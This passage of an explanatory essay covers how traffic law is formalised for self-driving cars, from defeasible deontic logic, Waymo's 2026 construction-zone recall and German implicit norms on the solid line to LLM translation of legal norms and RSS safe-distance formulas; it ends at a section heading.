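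This is a good reason to follow Prakken's proposal to write the rules in the first form and let a program compile them into the second. Lawyers can compare the first form with the legislation line by line, and when parliament amends an article, the programmer changes one line and compiles again. The second form helps engineers justify design choices, such as having the car choose the fastest lane in a jam. No single rule in the first form justifies this policy, because any rule might be overridden by another elsewhere in the code. After compilation, the designer can link the policy to Article 13 and see all the conditions under which it would not apply. Prakken thinks such compilation is feasible because James Delgrande and Torsten Schaub translated a logic with priorities into one without them in 2000.

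Neither form can supply an exception that nobody has written. Article 5 is the hardest to compile because no finite list of conditions defines "causing danger". A program that must recognise danger needs a way to apply vague terms.

### Defeasible deontic logic on a Queensland road

To use the first form directly, a computer needs a logic that tolerates conflicting rules. Defeasible deontic logic is one of these. It adds obligation, prohibition and permission to an older defeasible logic with five ingredients:

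- Facts, such as "this vehicle is a motorbike".
- Strict rules, which have no exceptions. A motorbike is a vehicle.
- Defeasible rules. In Queensland, a motorbike may normally pass slow traffic along the edge of the road.
- Defeaters, which block a conclusion without supporting its opposite. If the rider lacks the right class of licence, the software can no longer conclude that the motorbike may do this, but the defeater alone does not establish that it may not.
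- A superiority relation, written >, which ranks conflicting rules.

The logic accepts a conclusion if some rule for it applies and every applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger one. When two conflicting rules apply and neither is stronger, it accepts neither conclusion. Conflicting rules therefore don't lead to contradictory conclusions, but the car may have no conclusion to act on.

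Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, used this logic to check overtaking. Rule 140 of the Queensland code forbids a driver to overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. They wrote it as two rules and a priority:

- r140: ⇒ F(overtake)
- r140exc: clear view of approaching traffic, and can overtake safely ⇒ P(overtake)
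- r140exc > r140

Rule r140 has no conditions to the left of its arrow, so its prohibition on overtaking always applies. If both conditions of r140exc are true, that rule also applies and overrides r140, so the car may overtake. If the software cannot confirm one of these conditions, perhaps because a lorry blocks the camera, the prohibition stands by default and the car stays in its lane.

The logic takes as inputs whether conditions such as "clear view" are true. To determine this, Bhuiyan and colleagues built a database of the car's behaviour and surroundings and wrote 694 queries for it. Their data came from a driving simulator that recorded every 0.05 seconds, so one overtaking manoeuvre of 11.1 seconds became 222 separate checks. The car passed all the checks they show except the one at 5.9 seconds, when it had not kept a safe distance from an oncoming vehicle, and the system classed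 the whole manoeuvre as illegal.

That verdict makes sense for an examiner but would come too late for a driver, because at 5.9 seconds the car is probably alongside the other vehicle, where a prohibition on overtaking is of little use. A planner would have to apply the same rule to predicted positions before the car pulls out. It would also have to decide how to treat a single bad reading lasting a twentieth of a second, which on a real road could just be sensor noise.

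The main test used eight traffic scenarios with five manoeuvres each. In each scenario, one manoeuvre was clearly legal, one clearly illegal, and three close to a threshold. If the system put the safe distance at ten metres, for instance, nine or eleven would be borderline. Eight driving instructors and 24 ordinary drivers watched videos of the manoeuvres and gave 400 verdicts in total. On average, they agreed with the system in 84% of the clear cases and 59% of the borderline ones. Of the 122 disagreements, 95 concerned borderline manoeuvres.

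Bhuiyan and colleagues take the 59% as a sign that the borderline cases really were borderline. That is fair, but a coin toss would have agreed about half the time, so the figure cannot show that the system's thresholds are right. The 84% is also hard to interpret, because some participants, including instructors, called a manoeuvre illegal for overtaking on the left, which Queensland allows in several situations. If the participants do not know the law, their agreement with the system is weak evidence that it applies the law correctly. The experiment also did not compare the system with one that lacked priorities, so it mostly tested the queries and their thresholds, and tested the logic only slightly.

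A longer rule shows how encoding can introduce errors. In a chapter of *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022), the Queensland group encodes rule 141, which forbids overtaking on the left, as one prohibition and seven permissions that can override it. One permission covers stationary vehicles. The law requires only that the driver can pass safely on the left, but the encoded version requires that the driver can do so in a marked lane. On a road without lane markings, a car using this version might wait behind a stopped vehicle that it could legally pass. The answer would be wrong even though the priorities are correct and the logic works. The group acknowledges that only courts can interpret the law with authority, so there is no official encoding to check against.

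Computing the answers quickly enough is less of a problem. Manas and Paschke's *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* includes decidability and scalability among the considerations for formalising traffic rules, meaning that the computer must always reach an answer and must cope with a large rulebook. Basic defeasible logic does well on both. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that its computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the rulebook.

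Some researchers leave priorities out. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) turns the UK Highway Code into 313 rules for a program that a car can consult as it drives. The car reports its situation and intentions, and the program returns a list of actions marked "must" or "should", depending on whether the law backs them. The paper notes the same ranking that Dutch law has, with officers above temporary signs, temporary signs above permanent ones, and ordinary rules at the bottom, but the program does not implement it or check whether its recommendations conflict. The car can reasonably put a "must" before a "should", but if an officer waves it through a red light, it might receive two "musts". Leaving priorities out keeps the program simple, but the car then has to resolve such conflicts itself, which is the hardest part of the problem.

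### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's freeway incidents of 2026 are examples of such conflicts. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, which Waymo submitted on 17 June, describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, describes a similar drive in which the car sped up after Slade saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

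Press accounts of the recall, such as Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026), mention only a failure to recognise the closures. Waymo describes the defect more broadly, saying its cars could enter a construction zone through "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the zone. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause blank. It attributes the April events in Phoenix only to a failure of recognition, but uses the "and/or" description for the seven cars of 18 May.

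The two halves of that phrase describe different errors. A simplified rulebook for the situation might read:

- w1: freeway lane ahead ⇒ P(drive in it)
- w2: cones close the lane ⇒ F(drive in it)
- w3: hazard in the car's present lane ⇒ O(move away from it)
- w2 > w1

In an error of perception, the software does not register that cones close the lane. Rule w2 therefore does not apply, and the software correctly infers from w1 that the car may drive there. In an error of priority, the software registers the closure, but a slow lorry in the open lane triggers w3, and the software ranks avoiding the lorry above staying out of the closed lane. The car follows the same path in both cases, so a video cannot distinguish them. An engineer could distinguish them by replaying the drive in simulation with the closure entered by hand. If the car now stays out of the lane, its perception was at fault,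 and if it still enters, its ranking was. Waymo's software may contain nothing that looks like these rules, and its "prioritizing" may mean the weights by which the planner scores possible paths, but the replay would still work.

Adding w2 > w3 would be too simple a repair, because swerving between the cones may be the best response to a car coming the wrong way down the open lane, provided that nobody is working in the closed lane. For a slow lorry, braking is enough. The closure should therefore take priority over any hazard that the car can deal with inside its own lane, with a narrow exception for the rest. A ranking with conditions can express this, unlike a fixed ranking of whole rules.

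Failures of perception are also more dangerous with closed lanes than under the Queensland overtaking rule. That rule forbids overtaking until the car establishes that it is safe, so a car that can't perceive enough doesn't overtake. A freeway lane is open until something closes it, so a car that fails to detect the closure will drive into the construction zone.

Maps can make this worse. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) points out that when a road changes suddenly, a car's detailed map can fail to match what its sensors detect. The map records the permanent layout, and the cones are a temporary change to it. Software that relies too heavily on the map would in effect rank permanent arrangements above temporary ones, the reverse of Article 63a, even though its engineers might see this as a perception problem.

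Waymo's repair dealt with both kinds of error. According to the amended report that NHTSA received on 2 July, the new software recognised construction zones better and gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car *might* be in such a zone. This partly reverses the default, because the car no longer has to confirm a closure before it slows down. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify closures planned in advance, so cars have less need to detect them on their own.

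Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. Public freeway rides returned only on 29 July, first in Phoenix, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported. The Bay Area and Los Angeles were to follow within days, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

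Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after the repair, and Infobae counts 11 that did so from 1 October onwards. Three of them drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, which led to California's ban. On 6 November Waymo changed where and when its cars could operate, to keep them away from freeway closures, but three more drove through coned-off sections on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, and none of the three hit anything. Waymo then recalled about 4,500 vehicles. The summer's software was meant to correct both recognition and ranking, so the new incidents alone do not show which of the two failed again.

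### The traffic break and the ban

A different problem arose on 6 November, when a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a traffic break, in which Highway Patrol cars slow the vehicles behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

An error of ranking is less likely here than in the construction zones, because no emergency seems to have required the car to pass. If the car registered the patrol car only as a slow vehicle, what it lacked was a rule that connects what the sensors detect with what the law requires:

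- patrol car with lights on weaves across the lanes ⇒ this counts as an order not to pass

Bhuiyan and colleagues call such a rule constitutive because it defines what something counts as, whereas a prescriptive rule requires, forbids or permits an action. Without the constitutive rule, the duty to obey officers never applies, however high it ranks. Prakken had noticed an early version of the problem. He cites a 2014 magazine article that described Google's cars as detecting pedestrians only as moving columns of pixels, so that a car might avoid hitting a police officer but ignore the officer's signals.

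Waymo's statement about the ban, as Kelety quotes it, addresses the construction zones but does not explain the attempt to pass. The summer's software improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. If there was no such zone on Interstate 280 that day, the improvement would not have helped.

California's ban, which the DMV announced only on 17 November, also covers driverless testing on the state's freeways, though Waymo still tests with specialists behind the wheel. The ban was still in force on 25 November, when Infobae reported the new recall. According to CBS News, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

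"Detect and respond" covers errors of perception and errors of priority, but a test could easily miss errors of priority. A car that recognises every cone will stay out of a closed lane as long as the open lane is clear, even if it ranks the closure too low. Testers also have to put something in the open lane that the car would normally avoid to find out how it ranks the closure.

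## Vague terms and the unwritten rules behind the traffic code

A robot taxi in a German town comes up behind a delivery van parked in its lane. A solid white line separates the lane from oncoming traffic, and the taxi can pass the van only by crossing it. German traffic regulations, which list the line as Sign 295, forbid drivers to cross it or drive on it. No sign, light or police officer overrides the prohibition here, so software that applied the written rules and their order of priority would keep the taxi behind the van until the van left. However, German courts have let human drivers cross the line to pass a parked vehicle since the 1950s, provided they endanger nobody.

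This exception is an implicit norm, a binding rule that courts or legal scholars have formulated but the written code leaves out. In Germany, it makes crossing the line to pass a parked van lawful, rather than a breach that everyone forgives.

### Vagueness and open texture

The code also contains vague terms, which have borderline cases that no further facts would settle. Article 68 of the Dutch Regulations requires drivers to stop at an amber light unless they are so close that stopping is "not reasonably possible". At 50 kilometres per hour, a taxi 80 metres from the light can stop easily and a taxi five metres away cannot. Somewhere in between, careful drivers would disagree, even if they knew the exact speed, distance and tyre grip.

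A term has open texture if its application to new cases is not settled in advance. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945, and H. L. A. Hart later brought it into the philosophy of law. An example is the word "possible" in the Dutch rule that drivers must keep as far right as possible. Prakken argues that "possible" cannot mean physically possible here, and reads the rule as requiring drivers to keep as far right as is reasonable in the traffic. What is reasonable depends on cyclists, potholes and the doors of parked cars, and on things that no lawmaker has thought of. Parliament could remove the vagueness by prescribing a fixed distance from the kerb, such as half a metre, but that distance would be wrong in some situations, for example when the gutter is flooded.

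The term "causing danger" in Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act is vague and open-textured. Prakken points out that the concrete traffic rules already make much of it precise, because they describe most of the ways drivers endanger one another. The dangers they leave out are the hardest to describe in advance.

Some terms that people understand easily are hard for a machine to apply. For example, Dutch road users must not cut across a motorised funeral procession. Most adults can recognise one, but a car has to do so from its sensor data, and a more exact legal definition would not help it much.

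A programmer needs different remedies for vague terms, open texture and implicit norms. The programmer can replace a vague term with a number, at the risk of putting the boundary in the wrong place, but no number removes open texture. An implicit norm may be quite precise once found, but finding it takes legal research.

### Finding the rules behind Sign 295

Borges and colleagues, a group of lawyers at Saarland University, think this research hardly happens. Their chapter, in the same 2022 workshop proceedings as the Queensland encoding, divides formalisation into three phases: determining what the rules are, choosing a logic, and choosing a form that a computer can process. They find that work on self-driving cars has dealt almost exclusively with the last two, and they call the neglect of the first "a fatal flaw".

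The charge is a little too strong. The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes how Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues worked with lawyers to base their formal version of the German "sufficient distance" on court interpretations. Prakken had also found the Dutch Supreme Court's ruling on special manoeuvres. But in both cases a programmer could tell from the legislation that something was missing, because a term was vague or two rules conflicted. The text of Sign 295 is clear, so it gives a programmer no reason to look for an exception.

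The Saarland group's lawyers therefore systematically searched two legal databases and a collection of traffic cases going back to 1949. They found 173 decisions on the solid line, but only 35 formulated a norm. Three to five lawyers examined each relevant passage. One proposed a sentence of the form "if ..., then ...", and the others, having interpreted the passage independently, accepted it or suggested another wording. They discussed any differences and then voted. They then checked that the norm was recognised, which required either one decision of the highest court or two decisions of other courts, with no decision to the contrary.

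This produced 21 norms by the chapter's main count, though one passage gives 16. All of them passed the test of recognition. Eleven legal commentaries added four norms that the courts had not formulated. The written regulation contains only two norms, which forbid crossing the line and require traffic to keep to the right of it.

The norm for the parked van allows a driver to cross the line to pass a vehicle that is parked, or that is stopping for more than a short time, if this endangers no other traffic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists another norm from the German courts that limits this one. A driver may not cross the line to pass a car that is waiting for a gap in oncoming traffic so that it can turn left. A lidar detects both obstacles as stationary vehicles in the lane, but the law treats them differently because of why they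 have stopped, so the taxi has to determine the reason before it can apply the right norm.

Other norms concern what people may expect of one another. The Federal Court of Justice held in 1987 that if a lane is too narrow for overtaking without crossing the line, the driver in front may rely on not being overtaken. The claimant had turned into a gap in the barrier while a bus was overtaking her. A robot taxi needs this norm to predict what others will do, because a driver who relies on it may turn without expecting anyone alongside.

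An implicit norm that fills a gap in the code can itself contain vague terms. For example, in 1960 the higher regional court in Hamm held that an obstacle lasting only a moment does not justify crossing the line. The taxi cannot predict whether the driver of a van with its hazard lights on will return in twenty seconds or twenty minutes. The method also finds norms only for situations that somebody took to court, and it will miss some of those because German courts below the highest level publish decisions at their own discretion.

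### One rule in four stages

A team of lawyers needed 173 decisions to cover a single road marking, so it is easy to see why language models appeal. In *Translating German traffic cases into logical rules*, Satoh (2025) describes using GPT-4o to extract implicit norms from German traffic decisions, which would automate part of the neglected first phase. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) applies a similar idea to single vague terms. It prompts a model to extract the reasons a judge gave for deciding, for instance, whether a place was a "dwelling". The model then writes a general interpretation from the reasons in many judgments.

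Zin and colleagues tested the later phases. They took twenty norms that German courts had derived from Sign 295 and had GPT-4.1 translate them into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules. They compared three methods:

- In the first, the model received the norm in ordinary English, with 19 worked examples of other translations. It got 12 of the 20 right (60%).
- In the second, the norm was in a form of Logical English, a restricted English that leaves less room for ambiguity, again with 19 examples. It got 11 right (55%).
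- In the third, the model received ordinary English and no examples, but the prompt led it through four stages. It got 15 right (75%).

One of the twenty norms forbids drivers on a road with a solid white line from using the oncoming lane when overtaking. The four stages deal with it as follows.

1. The model extracts the parts of the sentence. The agent is the driver, the action is overtaking, the method is using the oncoming lane, the condition is the solid line, and the norm is a prohibition without exceptions. The model also lists facts that the sentence takes for granted, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.
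2. It describes the scene in plain language. A driver is behind a slower vehicle on a road with two lanes, and to overtake would have to cross the line into the lane for oncoming traffic.
3. It turns the scene into a logical rule. Slightly simplified, the rule is: driver and slower vehicle in the same lane, next lane carries oncoming traffic, solid white line between the lanes, driver overtakes by using the next lane ⇒ F(overtake).
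4. It prints the parts, the scene, the rule and a short explanation together, so that a person can check how it got from the sentence to the code.

The third stage correctly includes "by using the next lane" among the conditions. Without that condition, the rule would also forbid overtaking within the lane, which another of the twenty norms allows. The first stage is less reliable. One of the facts it supplies is that a road with a solid white line has at least two lanes, one for each direction. This causes no error here, but solid lines also mark the edges of roads, which several of the other norms concern.

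With so few norms, it is uncertain whether the four-stage prompt is better than the prompt with ordinary English. It succeeded on four norms where the other failed, and failed on one where the other succeeded. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. People had also done some of the work in advance. Lawyers had extracted the norms from the decisions, and every prompt included a list of 60 predicates (names for properties and relations, such as "driving on"), which Zin and colleagues took from earlier translations by hand.

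### Where the translations fail

All three methods failed on the same three norms:

- If the lane is too narrow for overtaking without crossing the line, the driver must not begin to overtake.
- Crossing the line is not in itself a violation of the separate prohibition on overtaking.
- A pedestrian crossing the road may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane.

Zin and colleagues explain only the first failure, saying that the translations lost the causal link between the narrow lane and the prohibition. The other two failures may have happened because those norms do not require, forbid or permit an action. One states what does not count as a certain breach, and the other states what somebody may believe. A program whose rules all end in an obligation, a prohibition or a permission cannot naturally express either, so a stronger model might also fail unless it could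 translate them into a richer logic.

The four-stage prompt's two remaining errors look more like ordinary slips, because the model translated both norms correctly from controlled English. One norm forbids stopping if this obstructs traffic or leaves less than three metres to the line. The other forbids crossing the line at the left-hand edge of the road to park on the verge. Models newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, would probably make fewer such errors, but no rerun with a 2026 model seems to have appeared.

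A translation can also count as correct but be of little use to a car. One of the twenty norms allows overtaking if the driver keeps "a sufficient distance" from others, and another allows crossing the line "only in exceptional cases". The four-stage prompt's translations of both got full marks. As Zin and colleagues note, the model often turned such phrases into a predicate like "safe distance" without specifying what distance is safe. This is faithful to the norm, but a car cannot apply the predicate until somebody defines it.

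The same thing happened in Britain with the amber light. Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, translate rules of the UK Highway Code into Logical English. For rule 175 the model produced, in effect:

- d1: light not green ⇒ O(stop behind the line)
- d2: amber light, and the car has crossed the line or is so close that stopping might cause a collision ⇒ P(go on)

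In the model, the Highway Code's phrase "so close that stopping might cause a collision" is a single, unanalysed condition. Because an amber light is not green, a car right at the line has both a duty to stop (d1) and permission to go on (d2), and the translation does not rank d2 above d1. Three reviewers assessed the translations of this rule and three others. By majority vote, they judged three of the four faithful to the source but only one fully correct.

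Missing priorities are easier to fix than vague terms, because a person who knows the code can add them quickly. Some systems include a human in the process from the start. One is TR2MTL, an earlier approach cited by Zin and colleagues, which uses a language model to translate traffic rules into temporal logic, a logic for statements about time.

### Matching provisions to scenes

Even with a perfect translation, the car has to identify which provisions apply to the street in front of it. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and drew up 227 tags for features of a traffic scene, such as "T-intersection". They compared methods for finding the tags that describe when each provision applies, all using Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025.

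Precision is the share of assigned tags that are correct, and recall is the share of correct tags that the method finds. A method that assigned every tag to every provision would have perfect recall but very low precision. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.193 | 0.956 | 0.304 |
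| Model trained further on tagged provisions | 0.873 | 0.390 | 0.441 |
| Model with passages from a guide to scenarios | 0.397 | 0.925 | 0.513 |
| Jian and colleagues' method | 0.763 | 0.953 | 0.804 |

The F1 scores are slightly lower than the reported precision and recall would give, presumably because the researchers calculated F1 for smaller units and then averaged the scores.

The model alone assigned far too many tags. It often added "intersection" to provisions that mentioned traffic lights but not intersections, because the two usually occur together. Further training made it answer "no" too often, since each provision has only a few tags and "no" is usually right. Jian and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a separate short string of artificial input for each tag, which works like a learned definition. This raised F1 by 0.291 over the best alternative. They report the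 gain as 29.1%, but it is 29.1 percentage points, a relative increase of more than 50%.

Superfluous tags would make the car overlook laws that apply, because the system retrieves a provision only if the scene has all of the provision's tags. If a rule about traffic lights is wrongly tagged "intersection", the car will not retrieve it at a pedestrian light in the middle of a block. Even with the best method, roughly one assigned tag in four was wrong, which is too many for a car to rely on without human checking.

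The model then turned the retrieved provisions into instructions for the car, and Jian and colleagues compared the wording with instructions that people had written. Their method's F1 score for shared words was 0.733 for obligations and 0.772 for prohibitions, about twice the scores of the best alternatives. Shared words are a rough test of a legal instruction because a single wrong number can make the instruction useless.

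They also built a monitor that checks a car's driving against the derived requirements, and used it on 20 automated driving systems at a national competition in China. It detected illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as changing lanes over a solid white line, in 85% of them, and experts confirmed the findings. The scenarios were designed to provoke violations, so the figure does not describe ordinary driving. Like the driver, a monitor has to account for the unwritten exceptions. In Germany, a monitor programmed only with the text of Sign 295 would report every taxi that lawfully crossed the line to pass a parked van.

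### Does open texture defeat formalisation?

There is a general argument that translating the traffic code into formal rules will never be enough. Somebody has to write a formal rule's conditions before the cases arise, in terms a computer can check. But how an open-textured term applies to a new kind of case is settled only afterwards, usually by a court that considers the rule's purpose. Any fixed set of conditions will therefore conflict with the law sooner or later. A better language model would not solve this problem, because there may be no correct answer until a court decides.

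Prakken accepts much of this, including that rules with exceptions and priorities cannot by themselves handle open texture. He also does not expect much from the field's models of reasoning with precedents. A well-known one, HYPO, generates arguments for both sides of a case, which a car does not need. Learning from past decisions would require many consistent cases with a known set of relevant factors, but Dutch case law on accident liability has too few cases, and they are not consistent enough. The solid line was a more favourable case because the German courts had produced short norms that hardly contradicted one another.

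He replies that a car needs only a policy for compliance, not the full legal meaning of a term. Such a policy is a concrete constraint on the car's behaviour that puts the term into practice. A judge has to decide whether a borderline manoeuvre was lawful, but a driver can often avoid borderline manoeuvres. If the policy allows only conduct that clearly satisfies the term, it can be much narrower than the term and still keep the car within the law.

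A robot taxi can comply with some vague rules by interpreting them cautiously. Dutch law allows drivers to use the hard shoulder of a motorway only in an emergency and to sound the horn only to avert danger. The taxi can comply with the first rule by staying off the shoulder except in a few obvious emergencies, so it doesn't need to predict how a court would rule on doubtful ones. A cautious choice is harder to find at an amber light, because braking sharply satisfies the duty to stop but may cause a collision from behind. If the taxi slows down before every green light, it will less often be too close to stop safely when the light changes, but it will also hold up traffic.

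Erring on the side of caution does not guarantee compliance with Article 5, because the article forbids impeding traffic as well as endangering it. A policy of driving slowly, like that of Google's test car, avoids danger but can still break the law. Prakken concedes that policies for such general clauses are harder to write. He suggests that industry and government develop standards together, perhaps drawing on the guidelines that insurers use to settle claims among themselves.

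Measurements of human driving are another possible source. The 2025 survey describes a group that analysed hundreds of lane changes to find how far a car typically moves sideways before it interferes with others. Such data show what is customary among drivers, which a court may accept as evidence of what is reasonable but does not have to.

The reply works better for vagueness than for open texture. A safety margin protects a car whose programmers have put a boundary in slightly the wrong place, but it doesn't help in circumstances they never considered. For example, a policy of driving half a metre from the kerb, and further out when there are cyclists, may be cautious in every situation the programmers imagined but still take the car through a flooded gutter with an open drain underneath.

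Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, allow for such circumstances when they encode parts of the Highway Code. They accept that nobody can list every exception, so they add a general term for "abnormal situations", which either a listed exception or something the car encounters on the road can satisfy. Predicate completion, by contrast, treats the list of exceptions as complete. The general term does not define what counts as abnormal, and a car that used it too freely could excuse almost anything. But the car has to justify each use, and a separate program assesses the justification. An operator could also use the recorded justifications to find recurring situations and write explicit exceptions for them, much as the German courts did for parked vehicles.

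## Turning rules into measurable limits on distance and time

German law requires a driver to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. A robot taxi cannot apply this rule until somebody turns "far enough" into metres. A gap that is more than long enough in a side street is dangerously short on a motorway, so engineers use a formula that calculates the distance from the speeds of the two cars.

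### A minimum gap between two cars

The best-known formula belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). All three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, among them "do not cut in recklessly" and "do not hit someone from behind". When one car follows another in the same lane, the gap must be at least:

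v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car must then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking by the front car that the formula allows for.

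The formula assumes that the front car brakes at b_max and stops after v_f²/(2·b_max) metres, while the rear car does not respond at first and may be speeding up. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives the distance it then needs to stop.

For example, two cars are travelling at 13.9 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car travels 7.2 metres before it brakes and another 27.8 metres before it stops. The front car stops after 12.1 metres, so the minimum gap is about 22.9 metres. If b_min is 6 instead of 4, the rear car needs 18.5 metres to brake, and the minimum gap falls to about 13.6 metres.

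When the gap gets too small, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is long enough again. If it is already standing still, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front. A collision can happen only after the gap has become too small, and the required response always ends with a safe gap or a stationary rear car, so the same reasoning applies the next time the gap gets too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that such collisions cannot happen, using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step. The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max.

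A taxi in traffic can work out its response to each nearby car separately and then obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This method could fail if the taxi also had a duty to speed up when somebody approaches fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate for one car and brake for another. Dutch law resolves such conflicts by giving some rules priority over others. RSS avoids this conflict by leaving out the duty to speed up.

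### Who bears the risk of a braking figure

Changing b_min from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens the gap by 9.3 metres. If every car were five metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap, a lane could carry about 2,700 cars an hour instead of 1,800. Everyone in the queue gains a little from the higher b_min, but the taxi must then be able to brake that hard in an emergency. Suppose it follows at the shorter gap of 13.6 metres, but worn tyres limit its braking to 4 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the taxi can hit it at about 31 kilometres per hour, and the people in that car had no say in the choice of b_min.

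The choice of b_max has similar consequences. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a taxi following 13.6 metres behind and braking at 6 can still hit it at about 19 kilometres per hour. A designer could rule this out by setting b_max to infinity, which assumes that every car ahead could stop instantly. With b_min at 4, the gap would then be 35 metres at city speed, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that traffic could not flow normally. They argue that regulation should set the parameters.

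*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in deontic terms, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The parameters determine where assertive driving becomes aggressive. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes them as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness", which developers can adjust to the place where the car drives. That description is fair, but it omits how the benefits and harms are distributed. Everyone in a queue of traffic benefits from a short gap between cars, while the harm falls on the few people involved in a collision.

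Even a regulator could not choose one set of figures for all roads. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that a gap long enough for an icy hill would be so long on a flat, dry road that few people would want to use the car. It proposes dividing driving conditions into many small regions, each with its own limits and proof of safety. The taxi then has to recognise which region it is in, and it would apply the wrong limits if it failed to notice a patch of ice.

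The response time matters just as much. In the first example, raising ρ from half a second to a full second lengthens the gap from 22.9 to 34.4 metres. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cases where computers outside the car do part of the driving. This effect could become important there, because any network delay would presumably add to ρ.

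### A motorway rule in temporal logic

The RSS formula gives a distance for a single instant, but a rule may also depend on what happened just before. If a van cuts in ahead of the taxi, the gap becomes too short through no fault of the taxi, which needs a few seconds to drop back. Temporal logic can express a rule that accounts for this, because it can specify what must be true before, at or after a given moment, and for how long.

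Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote rules for German motorways in metric temporal logic, which can also specify intervals in seconds. They first restated each rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it, and then translated it by hand, the step that Zin and colleagues gave to a language model. With shortened names, their rule on following distance is:

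G( same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front(ego, o) ∧ ¬O[0,3]( cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(o, ego)) ) ⇒ safe_distance(ego, o) )

Here "ego" is the car under examination and "o" is any other vehicle. From left to right, the formula reads:

- G, for "globally": at every moment, the following holds.
- same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front(ego, o): if the other vehicle is in the same lane and (∧) in front,
- ¬O[0,3]: and it is not the case (¬) that at least once (O) in the last three seconds
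- cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(o, ego)): the other vehicle was cutting in and, at the previous moment (P), was not,
- ⇒ safe_distance(ego, o): then the car keeps a safe distance from it.

The formula requires the car to always keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in within the last three seconds. The part with P identifies the moment the cut-in began. Without it, the taxi would have eight seconds to recover instead of three if a van took five seconds to drift across.

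Maierhofer and colleagues define "safe distance" outside the logic, with a formula like that of RSS but without the acceleration term. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) had already separated the rules from the definitions of their terms in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. They first wrote the rules abstractly, then gave each predicate a concrete meaning and verified it with a theorem prover. This lets a lawyer check the structure of a rule without the physics, and an engineer can change a braking figure while the rule stays the same.

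Some rules concern the order of events among several cars. German drivers have to zip merge where a lane ends, with cars from each lane taking turns. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, express this as a condition that the car directly ahead of you before the merge must not be directly ahead of you after it. RSS cannot state this rule because it compares cars two at a time, and the condition involves three. Esterle and colleagues also found that zip merging contradicts the ordinary right of way, and that the German regulations do not make either rule an exception to the other. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later extended the approach to junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*.

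### What recorded traffic showed

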